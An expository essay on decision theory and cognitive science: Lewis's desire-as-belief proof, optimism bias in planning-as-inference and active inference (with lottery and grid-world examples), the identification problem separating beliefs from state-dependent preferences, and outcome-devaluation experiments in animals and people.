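In "Desire as Belief" (1988) and "Desire as Belief II" (1996), David Lewis used decision theory to argue against the view that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it would be good. That view is more plausible than equating desire with a belief about what will happen. If the desirability of an outcome were just its probability, a commuter who became certain that she would be late would want to be late as much as she could want anything. Active inference avoids this result because the probability that C assigns to lateness does not rise to 1 when she becomes certain of it.

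Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out Lewis's thesis as an equation. In the notation used here, it is

V(A) = P(A°)

V(A) is how much the agent desires that A be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A°, which Lewis called "A-halo", is the proposition that A would be good, and P(A°) is how strongly she believes it. The thesis is that V(A) = P(A°) for any rational person, whatever she believes, so the two must stay equal as she learns.

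The argument also needs a rule for V. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's form of expected utility, averaging over the different ways A could come true:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A) × V(w)

Here w is one complete way things could be, and P(w|A) is its probability if A is true. Lewis's simpler proof, from 1996, is as follows.

1. Suppose the agent learns that A is true and nothing else. By Bayesian updating, her new probability for A° is her old probability for A° given A, or P(A°|A).
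2. Her desire for A stays the same, because the average in V(A) already assumed that A was true.
3. The equation held before she learned A, so V(A) = P(A°). It must also hold afterwards, so V(A) = P(A°|A).
4. It follows that P(A°|A) = P(A°). In other words, whether A is true can have no bearing on whether A would be good.
5. This must be so for every rational state of belief. But an agent who starts in a state where it is so can learn something that makes it false.

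As an example of the last step, suppose the commuter's company has decided whether to move its office, but she hasn't heard the result. A is "the office is moving" and A° is "a move would be good". She thinks the four combinations are equally likely. A colleague who has seen the papers then says, "If they've turned it down, they've turned down something good." This rules out the combination in which the office isn't moving and a move wouldn't be good, so she rescales the probabilities of the other three.

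| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| The office is moving, and a move would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The office is moving, and a move would not be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The office is staying, and a move would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The office is staying, and a move would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |
| Belief that a move would be good, P(A°) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Desire for a move, V(A) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

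Her belief that a move would be good has risen to 0.67. To find her desire, she considers only the possibilities in which the office is moving, and gives a value of 1 to a good move and 0 to a bad one. The remark contained no information about how good the move would be if it was going ahead, so these two possibilities are still equally likely and her desire remains 0.50. Her belief and desire, the two sides of the equation, were equal before the remark and now differ, although she has done nothing irrational.

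Lewis's original proof used a more general kind of updating, in which experience changes some probabilities without making anything certain. The degree of belief then changes as a weighted sum and the degree of desire as a ratio of two such sums, so an update can make them unequal. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring the two to be only nearly equal or proportional does not help, because the gap can be large in either direction.

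### Ways out of the argument

Other philosophers soon challenged Lewis's conclusion, including Price (1989) in *Defending desire-as-belief*. One way to defend the idea is to replace Lewis's equation with V(A) = P(A°|A), which says that a person wants A as much as she would believe it good *if it were true*. In the office example, both sides are then 0.50 before and after the remark. But this weakens the connection between belief and desire, because the commuter can become more confident that a move would be good without wanting it more.

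Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replaces belief in goodness with expected goodness, which is an average over how good an outcome might be. This is consistent with decision theory and accounts for differences of degree. Suppose someone is choosing between two new offices. The first is certain to be slightly better than her old one (a value of 1), and the second has an even chance of being much better (10) or no better (0). Lewis's equation would make her want the first office more, by 1 to 0.5, because she is certain that it would be good and gives the second only an even chance. Expected goodness favours the second by 5 to 1. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his version, so it does not decide between them.

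Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, offer three responses, each of which rejects a different assumption. The first is to replace Jeffrey's rule with a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates A by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. If moving has no effect on whether it is a good idea, a causal calculation would use the commuter's overall probability that a move would be good, so her desire would rise to 0.67 along with her belief. Lewis preferred causal decision theory for choosing actions, but he thought Jeffrey's theory was adequate for measuring how desirable a state of affairs is, as Hájek and Pettit explain. For example, winning a million dollars is very desirable even for someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

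The second way to escape the proof is to deny that it applies to real people. The proof assumes an agent with exact degrees of belief who updates them perfectly, and a connection between belief and desire might hold for people who fall short of this. The third is to deny that decision theory can express the anti-Humean view, in which case Lewis refuted only his own translation of that view into decision theory.

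Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that step 2, which assumes that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged, conflicts with the standard form of the theory Lewis was using. That theory assigns the same neutral value to everything the agent is certain of, so A loses any special value once she knows it is true. This weakens Lewis's proof but does not support the desire-as-belief thesis he was attacking, because they also refute a range of such theses without the assumption.

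Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proofs but argue that they don't cover every case, because Lewis assumes that A° remains the same proposition while the agent's beliefs change. If "good" depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, A° can change as well. After the colleague's remark, the commuter's desire of 0.50 could match her belief in a new proposition about what is good, instead of her belief in the old one. Lewis foresaw this and thought it too easy, since one can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that several established theories of ethics do make goodness or rightness depend on the agent in this way, so the change need not be a trick. It is still a problem for anyone who wants beliefs about goodness to be about something independent of the believer, because when the commuter changes her mind about the office, she may not be disagreeing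 with what she thought before.

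## What goes wrong when a planner assumes it will get what it wants?

An agent can plan by supposing that it has reached its goal and working out what it probably did to get there. Hagai Attias introduced this method, *planning as inference*, in 2003. It lets an agent choose actions with the same mathematics it uses to estimate states. But supposing success also raises the probability of any lucky event that would have helped. A planner that treats these raised probabilities as forecasts can end up relying on luck.

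### Working back from success

To plan in this way, the commuter adds a variable to her model that is true if she arrives on time. She then *conditions* on it, meaning she applies Bayesian updating as though she had observed that it was true. Suppose she is again choosing between walking and taking the bus, which has a 0.75 probability of running. She starts by treating the two plans as equally likely.

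| Plan and state of the bus | Starting probability | Chance of being on time | Product | Probability given that she is on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus, running | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3000 | 0.67 |
| Take the bus, not running | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, running | 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0.25 |
| Walk, not running | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.0375 | 0.08 |

Taking the bus now has a probability of 0.67 and walking 0.33, so she should take the bus. This is sensible, since the bus is twice as likely to get her there on time. But the probability that the bus is running has also risen, from 0.75 to 0.92, although she has learned nothing about it. If she takes the bus, that probability is 1, because she could not have arrived on time on a bus that wasn't running.

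The arithmetic is correct. A colleague who saw her arrive on time would be right to conclude that the bus had probably been running. But the commuter has only supposed that she will be on time, so she doesn't have that evidence. If she used the 1 as a forecast, she would see no point in checking the departure board before going to the stop. Nuijten and colleagues call this *optimistic inference*.

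### Why the planner buys a lottery ticket

Conditioning distorted the commuter's forecast but still favoured the better plan. When outcomes differ in how good they are, it can favour the worse plan. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes the usual way to handle rewards of different sizes. Each time step has an *optimality variable*, which is true with probability e raised to the reward at that step. The planner conditions on all of these variables being true, so the probability of a sequence of events becomes proportional to its ordinary probability times e raised to its total reward.

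Suppose an agent can buy a lottery ticket that pays a reward of 10 with a probability of 0.01 and otherwise pays nothing, or take a safe option that always pays 1. The average reward is 0.1 for the ticket and 1 for the safe option. The agent starts by treating the two choices as equally likely. (A probability cannot exceed 1, so strictly the designer should first subtract 10 from every reward, but this cancels out when the results are rescaled.)

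| Outcome | Starting probability | e raised to the reward | Product | Probability after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket wins | 0.005 | 22,026 | 110.13 | 0.983 |
| Ticket loses | 0.495 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.004 |
| Safe option | 0.5 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.012 |

The planner buys the ticket with probability 0.988. It forecasts a 99.6% chance that a ticket, once bought, will win, since 0.983 / (0.983 + 0.004) = 0.996.

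Levine traces this to the way the planner works backwards from the last step. If nothing is left to chance, it gives an action its immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows, as ordinary planning does. If the next state is uncertain, ordinary planning uses the average of the possible values. Conditioning uses the logarithm of the average of e raised to each value, which for the ticket is

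ln(0.01 × e^10 + 0.99 × e^0) = 5.40

The planner's score of 5.399 is far above the true average reward of 0.1, because the one very good outcome dominates the sum and bad outcomes hardly count. If a losing ticket gave a reward of −100 instead of 0, the average reward would fall to −98.9, but the planner's score would fall only to 5.395.

Buying the ticket can be rational. A gambler who knows the odds might consider a reward of 10 to be thousands of times better than a reward of 1, and would then buy the ticket while expecting to lose. An agent that forecasts a 99.6% chance of winning has a further problem, because it may rely on that figure in other decisions, such as whether to spend the prize money in advance.

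### Learning from lucky records

A *return-conditioned sequence model* can make the same mistake without an optimality variable. It learns from records of past attempts, each labelled with its total reward, or *return*. A user asks for a high return, and the model predicts what an agent that earned such a return would do next.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 ticket purchases, of which 10 won, and 1,000 safe choices. Every return of 10 in the records came from buying a ticket, so if the user asks for a return of 10, the model buys one. On average this earns 0.1. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model takes the safe option and earns 1. The model does better when the user asks for less, because a return of 10 requires luck.

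Paster and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2022. The records show that winners buy tickets, but not that buying tickets is a good way to win. One remedy is to label each record with the average return of similar attempts instead of its own return. All the ticket purchases would then be labelled 0.1 and the safe choices 1, so requesting the highest available return would lead the model to the safe option. Deciding which attempts are similar is the difficult part. If the model grouped the winning tickets separately, the problem would come back.

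### Keeping the odds fixed

Levine's solution lets the planner change only the probabilities of its own actions. It must take the probability of each result from its model of the world. Within these limits, the planner looks for the distribution over sequences of events that is closest, in KL divergence, to the one that conditioning produces.

The planner then maximises its average reward plus the entropy of its choices, a method known as *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*. In the lottery, it chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to that option's average reward. This gives e^0.1 = 1.105 for the ticket and e^1 = 2.718 for the safe option, or probabilities of 0.29 and 0.71. The planner still forecasts a 1% chance that a ticket will win.

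A probability of 0.29 may still seem high for an option with a tenth of the average reward, but it comes from the entropy term, which rewards the agent for varying its choices. Levine points out that this term matters less as rewards grow. If the designer multiplied all the rewards by 5, the probability of buying the ticket would fall to 0.01. With ordinary conditioning, the same change would make the agent almost certain to buy it.

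*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers the agent's whole *policy*, the rule that gives an action for each state, without using optimality variables. It makes policies with a higher average return more probable. The average uses the true odds, so a possible win counts only in proportion to its probability. Unlike Levine's method, it adds no reward for varied choices. The agent may be unsure which policy is best, but it does not try to increase that uncertainty.

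### What does the planning correction correct?

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, keep the exponentiated rewards but change two other things. They remove the entropy of the agent's actions from the quantity it maximises, and they add an adjustable number, λ, that multiplies the rewards before they are exponentiated. The score of an action becomes

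(1/λ) × ln(average of e^(λ × reward))

This equals the best value the planner can get from

average forecast reward − (1/λ) × KL divergence of the forecast from the true odds

The planner can forecast better odds than the true ones, but doing so lowers its score by a penalty that depends on λ. When λ is 1, it forecasts a 99.6% chance of winning. Its average forecast reward is then 9.96, and subtracting the penalty of 4.56 leaves the score of 5.40. As λ shrinks, the penalty for the same optimism grows, and as λ approaches zero the planner has to use the true odds. The safe option scores 1 whatever the value of λ.

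| λ | Ticket's score | Forecast of winning with a ticket | Chance of buying it, ordinary conditioning | Chance of buying it, corrected planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.027 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0 |

With λ at 1, removing the action entropy makes the planner slightly worse, because it is now certain to buy the ticket. The correction helps when λ is small. Ordinary conditioning then makes realistic forecasts but chooses almost at random, because small rewards have little effect once they are exponentiated. The corrected planner makes the same forecasts and always takes the safe option. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that their method gives the highest possible average reward as λ approaches zero.

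Some later descriptions of the correction leave out this condition. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) says that the correction penalises plans that depend on lucky events and makes the planner maximise expected reward. In the lottery, this is true only if λ is small or the designer separately makes the forecast match the true odds, though the paper's appendix acknowledges that different values of λ correspond to different attitudes to risk.

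The correction also changes how the planner values its own later choices. Suppose the commuter can take a taxi, which has a reward of 1.5, or go to the station, where she can board a fast train with a reward of 2 or a slow one with a reward of 0. No outcome depends on luck, so she should go to the station and take the fast train. But if conditioning starts with the two trains equally likely, the station scores ln((e^2 + e^0)/2) = 1.43, slightly less than the taxi. The planner lowers the station's score as if she might end up on the slow train by chance, even though she will choose which train to board. The corrected planner scores the station at 2.

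A planner can also avoid this mistake by looking for the best fixed sequence of actions, which here is "station, then fast train". Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues count this as a separate type of inference, called *marginal MAP*. Marginal MAP does worse than their method when the best later action depends on what has happened by then, and it is much harder to compute.

The corrected planner can handle problems with too many states to list. Twenty on-or-off features, for example, produce more than a million combinations. The researchers adapted *belief propagation*, which passes probabilities between small parts of a model instead of storing one enormous table. This makes the calculation approximate. They conclude from tests on artificial problems and tasks from the International Planning Competition that the older types of inference are adequate only when actions have fairly predictable results.

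### Three grid worlds

Active inference scores plans by their expected free energy, which rewards an agent for gaining information. The planning correction has no such reward. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) had already rewritten the correction as an extra term in the free energy. Nuijten and colleagues combine this term with others that reproduce expected free energy. One of these rewards *novelty*, information about fixed but unknown features of the world, such as the layout of a map.

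They tested the result in three small worlds, each with an unknown layout:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid with two hidden holes. It slips in the wrong direction 10% of the time. It can see every square, but less reliably from further away. A scan takes one step and makes all later readings almost exact.
- In RockSample, the agent moves around a four-by-four grid with three rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. Collecting a good rock earns 2, collecting a bad one costs 3, and leaving the grid earns 1. The agent can check a rock from a distance, but each check gives only one reading, which is more reliable from nearby.
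- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold on a five-by-five grid with four pits and a monster. It can sense that a hazard is nearby but not which square it is on. A scan sharpens its senses for a single step.

Each method had 1,000 attempts in each world.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
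| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and a term for uncertain next states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| An earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full objective | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method did as well as the full one in Frozen Lake because a scan there improves every later reading, so an agent that prefers clear observations has a reason to scan. In the other two worlds, a scan or check improves only one reading and is useful for what that reading shows about the layout. Only the full objective took this into account. In RockSample it collected 98.7% of the good rocks, and its average reward was about 4, the highest possible. An agent that knew which rocks were good would collect 1.5 of them on average, for a reward of 3, and earn another 1 for leaving.

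These results are good evidence for the novelty term but provide little evidence about the planning correction. Nuijten and colleagues report that the full objective beats versions that omit either the planning correction or the information terms. But the only version without the planning correction is ordinary inference, which also omits the information terms. The clearest test of the correction is therefore to compare the first two rows. The difference is small in Wumpus World, absent in RockSample, and within the margin of error in Frozen Lake. This is not surprising, since luck plays little part in how the agents move. They slip 10% of the time in Frozen Lake, 1% in Wumpus World, and never in RockSample.

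The RockSample result also depends on how the planners treat learning. Collecting an unchecked rock is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average, so the agents that ignored novelty walked straight to the exit. But an agent next to a rock could check it and collect it only if it was good, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average. As with the departure board, a planner that cares only about reward therefore has a reason to look first. These planners did not account for this because they kept their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning, and the novelty term makes up for that limitation.

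The scores also partly reflect how well the algorithms worked. The planner in the third row settled on a stable answer in at most 40% of trial runs in Wumpus World, at any setting tested. The full method usually settled, but the researchers had to tune it separately for each world and have no proof that it will always settle. Even with this tuning, it failed to reach the gold in more than half of its attempts.

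### Putting preferences into the forecast

Standard active inference avoids optimistic inference by keeping its preference distribution, C, out of the forecast. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, propose a different arrangement. They treat future observations as hidden states that time will eventually reveal, and put C directly into the model that predicts them. One quantity, the *generalised free energy*, then covers both perception and planning:

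generalised free energy of a plan = complexity + risk + ambiguity

Risk and ambiguity are the same as in expected free energy, and complexity again penalises a forecast for departing from what the model predicts the plan would lead to. The agent adjusts its forecast to minimise the total, which shifts the forecast towards preferred outcomes and towards states that the agent could observe clearly. Parr and Friston call this an optimistic distortion and connect it with psychological research on people's optimism about the future. The distortion is largest for the outcomes preferred under C and becomes weaker at earlier steps.

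The standard and generalised agents were compared in a T-shaped maze. The reward was in the left or right arm, and a cue in a third place showed which. An agent that went to the correct arm had a 90% chance of finding the reward, and once in either arm it could not leave. Both agents visited the cue first and then went to the arm it indicated. At the start, however, the standard agent expected to go to the cue and stay there, while the generalised agent expected to end up in one of the arms.

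In this case the optimistic forecast was more accurate. The standard agent compared fixed sequences of moves and did not account for the cue changing its plan. Staying by the cue probably looked better than guessing an arm before the agent had seen it. The generalised agent's preference for reward shifted its forecast towards the arms, where both agents went.

Parr and Friston suggest that action requires such optimism. They write that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we didn't believe we would eat dinner. Their own simulation counts against this, because the standard agent reached the reward without first expecting to. A shopper needs only to want dinner and to believe that buying food makes it more likely.

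The two arrangements can lead to different choices. Suppose both agents face the lottery with a C made from the exponentiated rewards. C then assigns a probability of 0.9998 to winning, 0.00012 to the safe option and 0.00005 to losing. The agents will see the result for certain, so ambiguity is zero.

| | Standard active inference | Generalised free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of winning with a ticket | 0.01 | 0.94 |
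| Ticket's score (lower is better) | 9.84 | 4.48 |
| Safe option's score | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Probability of buying the ticket | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The standard agent uses the true odds and prefers the safe option. The generalised agent can improve the ticket's score by expecting to win. Raising its forecast of a win from 0.01 to 0.94 adds 4.08 in complexity but reduces the risk from 9.84 to 0.39. It cannot improve the safe option's score this way because that option has only one possible result.

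Parr and Friston argue that the complexity cost favours plans that lead naturally to preferred outcomes, without the agent contradicting its model of the world. That is true when a good outcome is already likely, as it was in the maze once the agent had seen the cue. In the lottery, the complexity cost is too small to outweigh the apparent benefit of winning. The maze agent could also make its optimistic forecast come true by choosing the right arm, whereas the lottery agent can do nothing to affect whether it wins once it has bought a ticket.

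The combined objective of Nuijten and colleagues gives the same forecast of 0.94 in this example, because it lets the planner adjust the odds for a similar penalty. With the planning correction, the planner would then buy the ticket every time. None of their three worlds contains a gamble like this one, where the best outcome is very unlikely and the agent can't make it more likely.

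## Can behaviour show what an agent expects and what it prefers?

Someone who sees an agent buy a lottery ticket cannot tell from the purchase alone whether the agent expects to win or knows the odds and badly wants the prize. Observing more choices often helps, but if the value of a prize to the agent depends on the state in which it wins, even a complete record of its bets is consistent with many combinations of forecast and preference. Experimenters can learn more by changing either the forecast or the preference while holding the other fixed, but they still need a way to know what they have changed.

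### Two explanations for the same bets

Suppose a friend offers the commuter taxi vouchers that depend on the evening's weather. She is equally happy with an offer of one voucher if it rains and an offer of two if it stays dry. If a voucher is worth the same to her in either weather, this suggests she thinks rain is twice as likely as a dry evening, so her forecast of rain is 2/3. But a taxi may be more useful in the rain. If a voucher is worth twice as much to her then, she would make the same choices if she thought rain and dry weather were equally likely.

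| Offer | Rain has probability 1/2, and a voucher is worth 2 in rain and 1 if dry | Rain has probability 2/3, and a voucher is always worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One voucher if it rains | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One voucher if it is dry | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two vouchers if it is dry | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Three vouchers if it is dry | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| One voucher whatever the weather | 1.50 | 1.00 |

Each expected utility in the last column is two-thirds of the one beside it. This changes only the scale, so both explanations predict the same choice for every offer of vouchers.

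Many other explanations fit too. With *state-dependent utility*, the worth of a prize x in state s is U(s, x), and the expected utility of a bet is

Σ P(s) × U(s, x_s)

where x_s is what the bet pays in state s. Only the product of P and U affects the agent's choices. An observer can therefore replace P with any other distribution P′ that gives every state some probability, as long as he also replaces U(s, x) with U(s, x) × P(s) / P′(s). The commuter could even be 90% sure of rain, if a voucher were worth only 0.22 times as much to her in the rain as on a dry evening.

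Economists call this the identification problem. They usually avoid it by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state, which leaves only one probability distribution that fits the agent's choices (Tsakas, 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*). Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Leonard Savage, who agreed that it was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

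The assumption can also yield different probabilities for different prizes, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 200 yen to the dollar, and a trader thinks the two rates equally likely. A dollar is worth the same to her at either rate, so her bets in dollars suggest a probability of 1/2 for each. But a yen is worth twice as much at 100 to the dollar as at 200, so her bets in yen suggest a probability of 2/3 for the rate of 100. If one observer assumes that dollars have a constant value and another assumes that yen do, they will disagree about her forecast, and none of her bets will show who is right.

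### When the wrong explanation matters

Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 0.9, because a net gain of $90,000 then balances a loss of $10,000. If money would be worth twice as much to her with a healthy husband to share it, she must put the chance at 0.82, and if it would be worth nine times as much, at 0.5.

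An insurer who only wants to know which other policies she would buy can use any of these figures, because they all predict the same purchases. The choice of figure matters to someone who wants to know whether she will book a holiday for next summer, or to use her forecast as evidence about her husband's health. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) imagines a newcomer who consults a local expert about an election. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no prize could matter to her afterwards. She would therefore not bet on him, and the newcomer would be wrong to copy her bets.

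Paying people for accurate forecasts does not solve the problem. One common method, the *quadratic scoring rule*, pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the actual result. A person who is neutral about financial risk earns most, on average, by reporting her true forecast. But suppose the wife thinks her husband has an even chance of recovering and values money twice as much if he does. Under Tsakas's formula, the odds she reports are her true odds multiplied by the ratio of these values, so she reports 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. A researcher might conclude that hope had made her optimistic, although her true forecast is 0.5.

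Some kinds of state-dependent utility show up in behaviour. Baccelli discusses Mr. Smith, who bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. He thinks she has an even chance. If she died he would become more cautious about money, so a prize of x is worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event that is possible only if she lives, such as her leaving hospital by Friday, which has a probability of 0.1. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other bet. With a prize of 9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on her death. His preference would not change with the size of the prize if he always bet on whichever event he thought more likely.

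In another version, Mr. Smith would renounce worldly things if his wife died and would find money a burden, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death. An observer could also tell from this behaviour that his bets do not measure his forecast. An observer could not tell this from the commuter's bets, because they are consistent with a forecast of 2/3 even if her real forecast is 1/2.

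### What further evidence would help?

One way to separate forecasts from preferences is to ask what the agent would choose if the probabilities were different. The commuter's friend could ask her to suppose that the probability of rain is 1/2. If she would still accept one voucher in the rain in place of two on a dry evening, a voucher must be worth twice as much to her in the rain, and her own probability of rain must also be 1/2. If she would instead trade the vouchers one for one, they must be worth the same to her, and her own probability of rain must be 2/3.

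Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, built a formal theory on this idea, which requires the agent's actual choices to be consistent with those she would make under a hypothetical probability distribution. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* objects that this requirement does not guarantee a unique answer, because the theorist selects the hypothetical distribution arbitrarily. It recommends a related system by Karni and Schmeidler that does give a unique answer. Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, similarly asks the agent to consider hypothetical lotteries. These methods rely on the agent knowing what she would want in situations she may never face.

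Jacques Drèze introduced another approach in 1961, which uses cases in which the agent can influence the state. Her efforts to bring a state about provide evidence that an observer cannot get from ordinary bets. This approach cannot show what she believes about something already settled, such as the result of yesterday's operation.

Tsakas proposes using ordinary bets on a carefully chosen second event, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial that gives him either a promising drug or a placebo, with equal probability. A researcher asks his wife how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not. She may value money differently depending on whether he recovers, but given either outcome, she has no reason to care which treatment he had. The researcher can therefore reward her for accurate answers without distorting them.

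Suppose she answers 0.8 and 0.4. She also knows that the overall probability of receiving the drug is 0.5. If p is her forecast of recovery in the trial, then

0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5

so p is 0.25. She gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his taking the placebo and recovering. Since the probability of the placebo is 0.5, her forecast of recovery without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The method needs only two answers, but small errors in them can change the result considerably. If her second answer were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the final figure would fall from 0.1 to about 0.06. The researcher must also assume that she doesn't care about the treatment for its own sake, that she accepts the stated 0.5, and that she expects the placebo to have no effect. Tsakas says that researchers cannot test these assumptions from choices, but argues that they are easier to defend than the assumption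 that she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. A researcher worried about a placebo effect can use a different proxy, such as a gene that affects recovery and is carried by half of all men.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Tsakas's method doesn't really contradict this, because it gets the answer from choices only with the help of these untestable assumptions. But the problem may be less general than both papers suggest. Mononen argues in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that choices often determine both beliefs and utilities when an agent departs from expected utility theory.

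Tsakas assumes that the agent has an actual forecast, but much of the formal literature treats the probability only as part of a model of her choices. On that view, 1/2 and 2/3 describe the commuter equally well. *Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that models can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If so, evidence about how the agent's behaviour changes may help to distinguish between such models.

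### Making rats dislike their food

In an *outcome devaluation* experiment, researchers make an outcome less attractive without changing how the animal can get it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. The researchers then conditioned some of the rats to dislike the earned food and the rest to dislike the free food. When the rats were returned to the lever, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

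The lever produced no food during this test, so the rats could not learn directly that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought a certain food and that the food was bad. The control group shows that learning to dislike a food was not enough to produce the effect. A later test confirmed that the control group's aversion to the free food was about as strong as the other group's aversion to the earned food.

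This result is good evidence that the rats represented what pressing would bring separately from how much they wanted it. A rat that had merely learned to press whenever it saw the lever would have kept pressing. So would a rat that had stored a single value for pressing, based on past rewards, and could not update it without pressing for food again.

Researchers can also reduce an outcome's value by letting the animal have its fill of it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) gave mice 45 minutes to drink a flavoured liquid before a test. After limited training, mice pressed the lever less if they had just drunk the flavour it had previously produced than if they had drunk a different flavour.

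After long training, animals often keep pressing a lever for an outcome they no longer want. Psychologists attribute this to *habit*, in which a familiar situation triggers an action without the animal predicting its result. Habit also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour, because an overtrained rat may press the lever without wanting what it expects to get, or without expecting anything.

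The amount of training may not be the only cause. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) tested rats after extensive training on levers that made food available at different average intervals. In the first experiment, rats trained with 90-second intervals still responded to devaluation, while rats trained with 15-second intervals did not. However, the rats with the shorter intervals also had more exposure to the food.

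### Is it a habit or does the person still want the food?

Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of them until it lost its appeal. Those who trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who trained for three days did not. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the effect of overtraining as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but that now looks doubtful for humans.

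*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) discusses three later studies that did not reproduce Tricomi's result. In two of them, most participants kept pressing after devaluation, whether they had trained for one day or three. The researchers who ran those two studies suggested that the task was effective enough to create habits in a single day.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many participants still wanted the food. Participants did not have to eat it during the test and may have planned to save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, or pressed the keys because they were bored. If participants did still want the food, the researchers had mistaken a preference that survived devaluation for a habit, much as an observer might mistake the value of a taxi voucher for a forecast of rain.

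To make devaluation more reliable, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, then changed one of the two rewards into a financial loss. The amount of training again made no difference, but this time most participants stopped pressing for the outcome that lost them money. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the change. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found that habit-like behaviour was more common there, too, when devaluation had been less effective.

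This is fairly strong evidence that researchers had overestimated how often the task produces habits. It does not show that people have no habits, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think experiments need to limit people's ability to deliberate to reveal them. In other studies, people acted habitually when they had to respond very quickly but followed their goals when they had more time. In the new experiment, the researchers had expected all participants to fall into a single goal-directed group, but a two-group description fitted the data better. They also had not planned the reanalysis of the older data in advance.

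Another test changes what an agent should expect from an action without changing the value of the outcome. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. In three preregistered experiments, people with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training. They adjusted to the new effect of pressing, which is further evidence that habits do not form easily in this kind of task.

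### A nasty cue becomes attractive

Devaluation experiments show that an animal can stop pursuing something it used to like. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether an animal could start to want something it had only ever disliked.

Researchers trained 12 rats to associate metal levers with tastes. When one lever slid out of the wall, a tube in the rat's mouth delivered water about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by no liquid. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

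The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies behave as though they lacked salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The first time it appeared, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the third one. When the researchers later delivered the salt water, the rats showed signs of liking it. After several days with access to normal amounts of salt, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the very salty water again.

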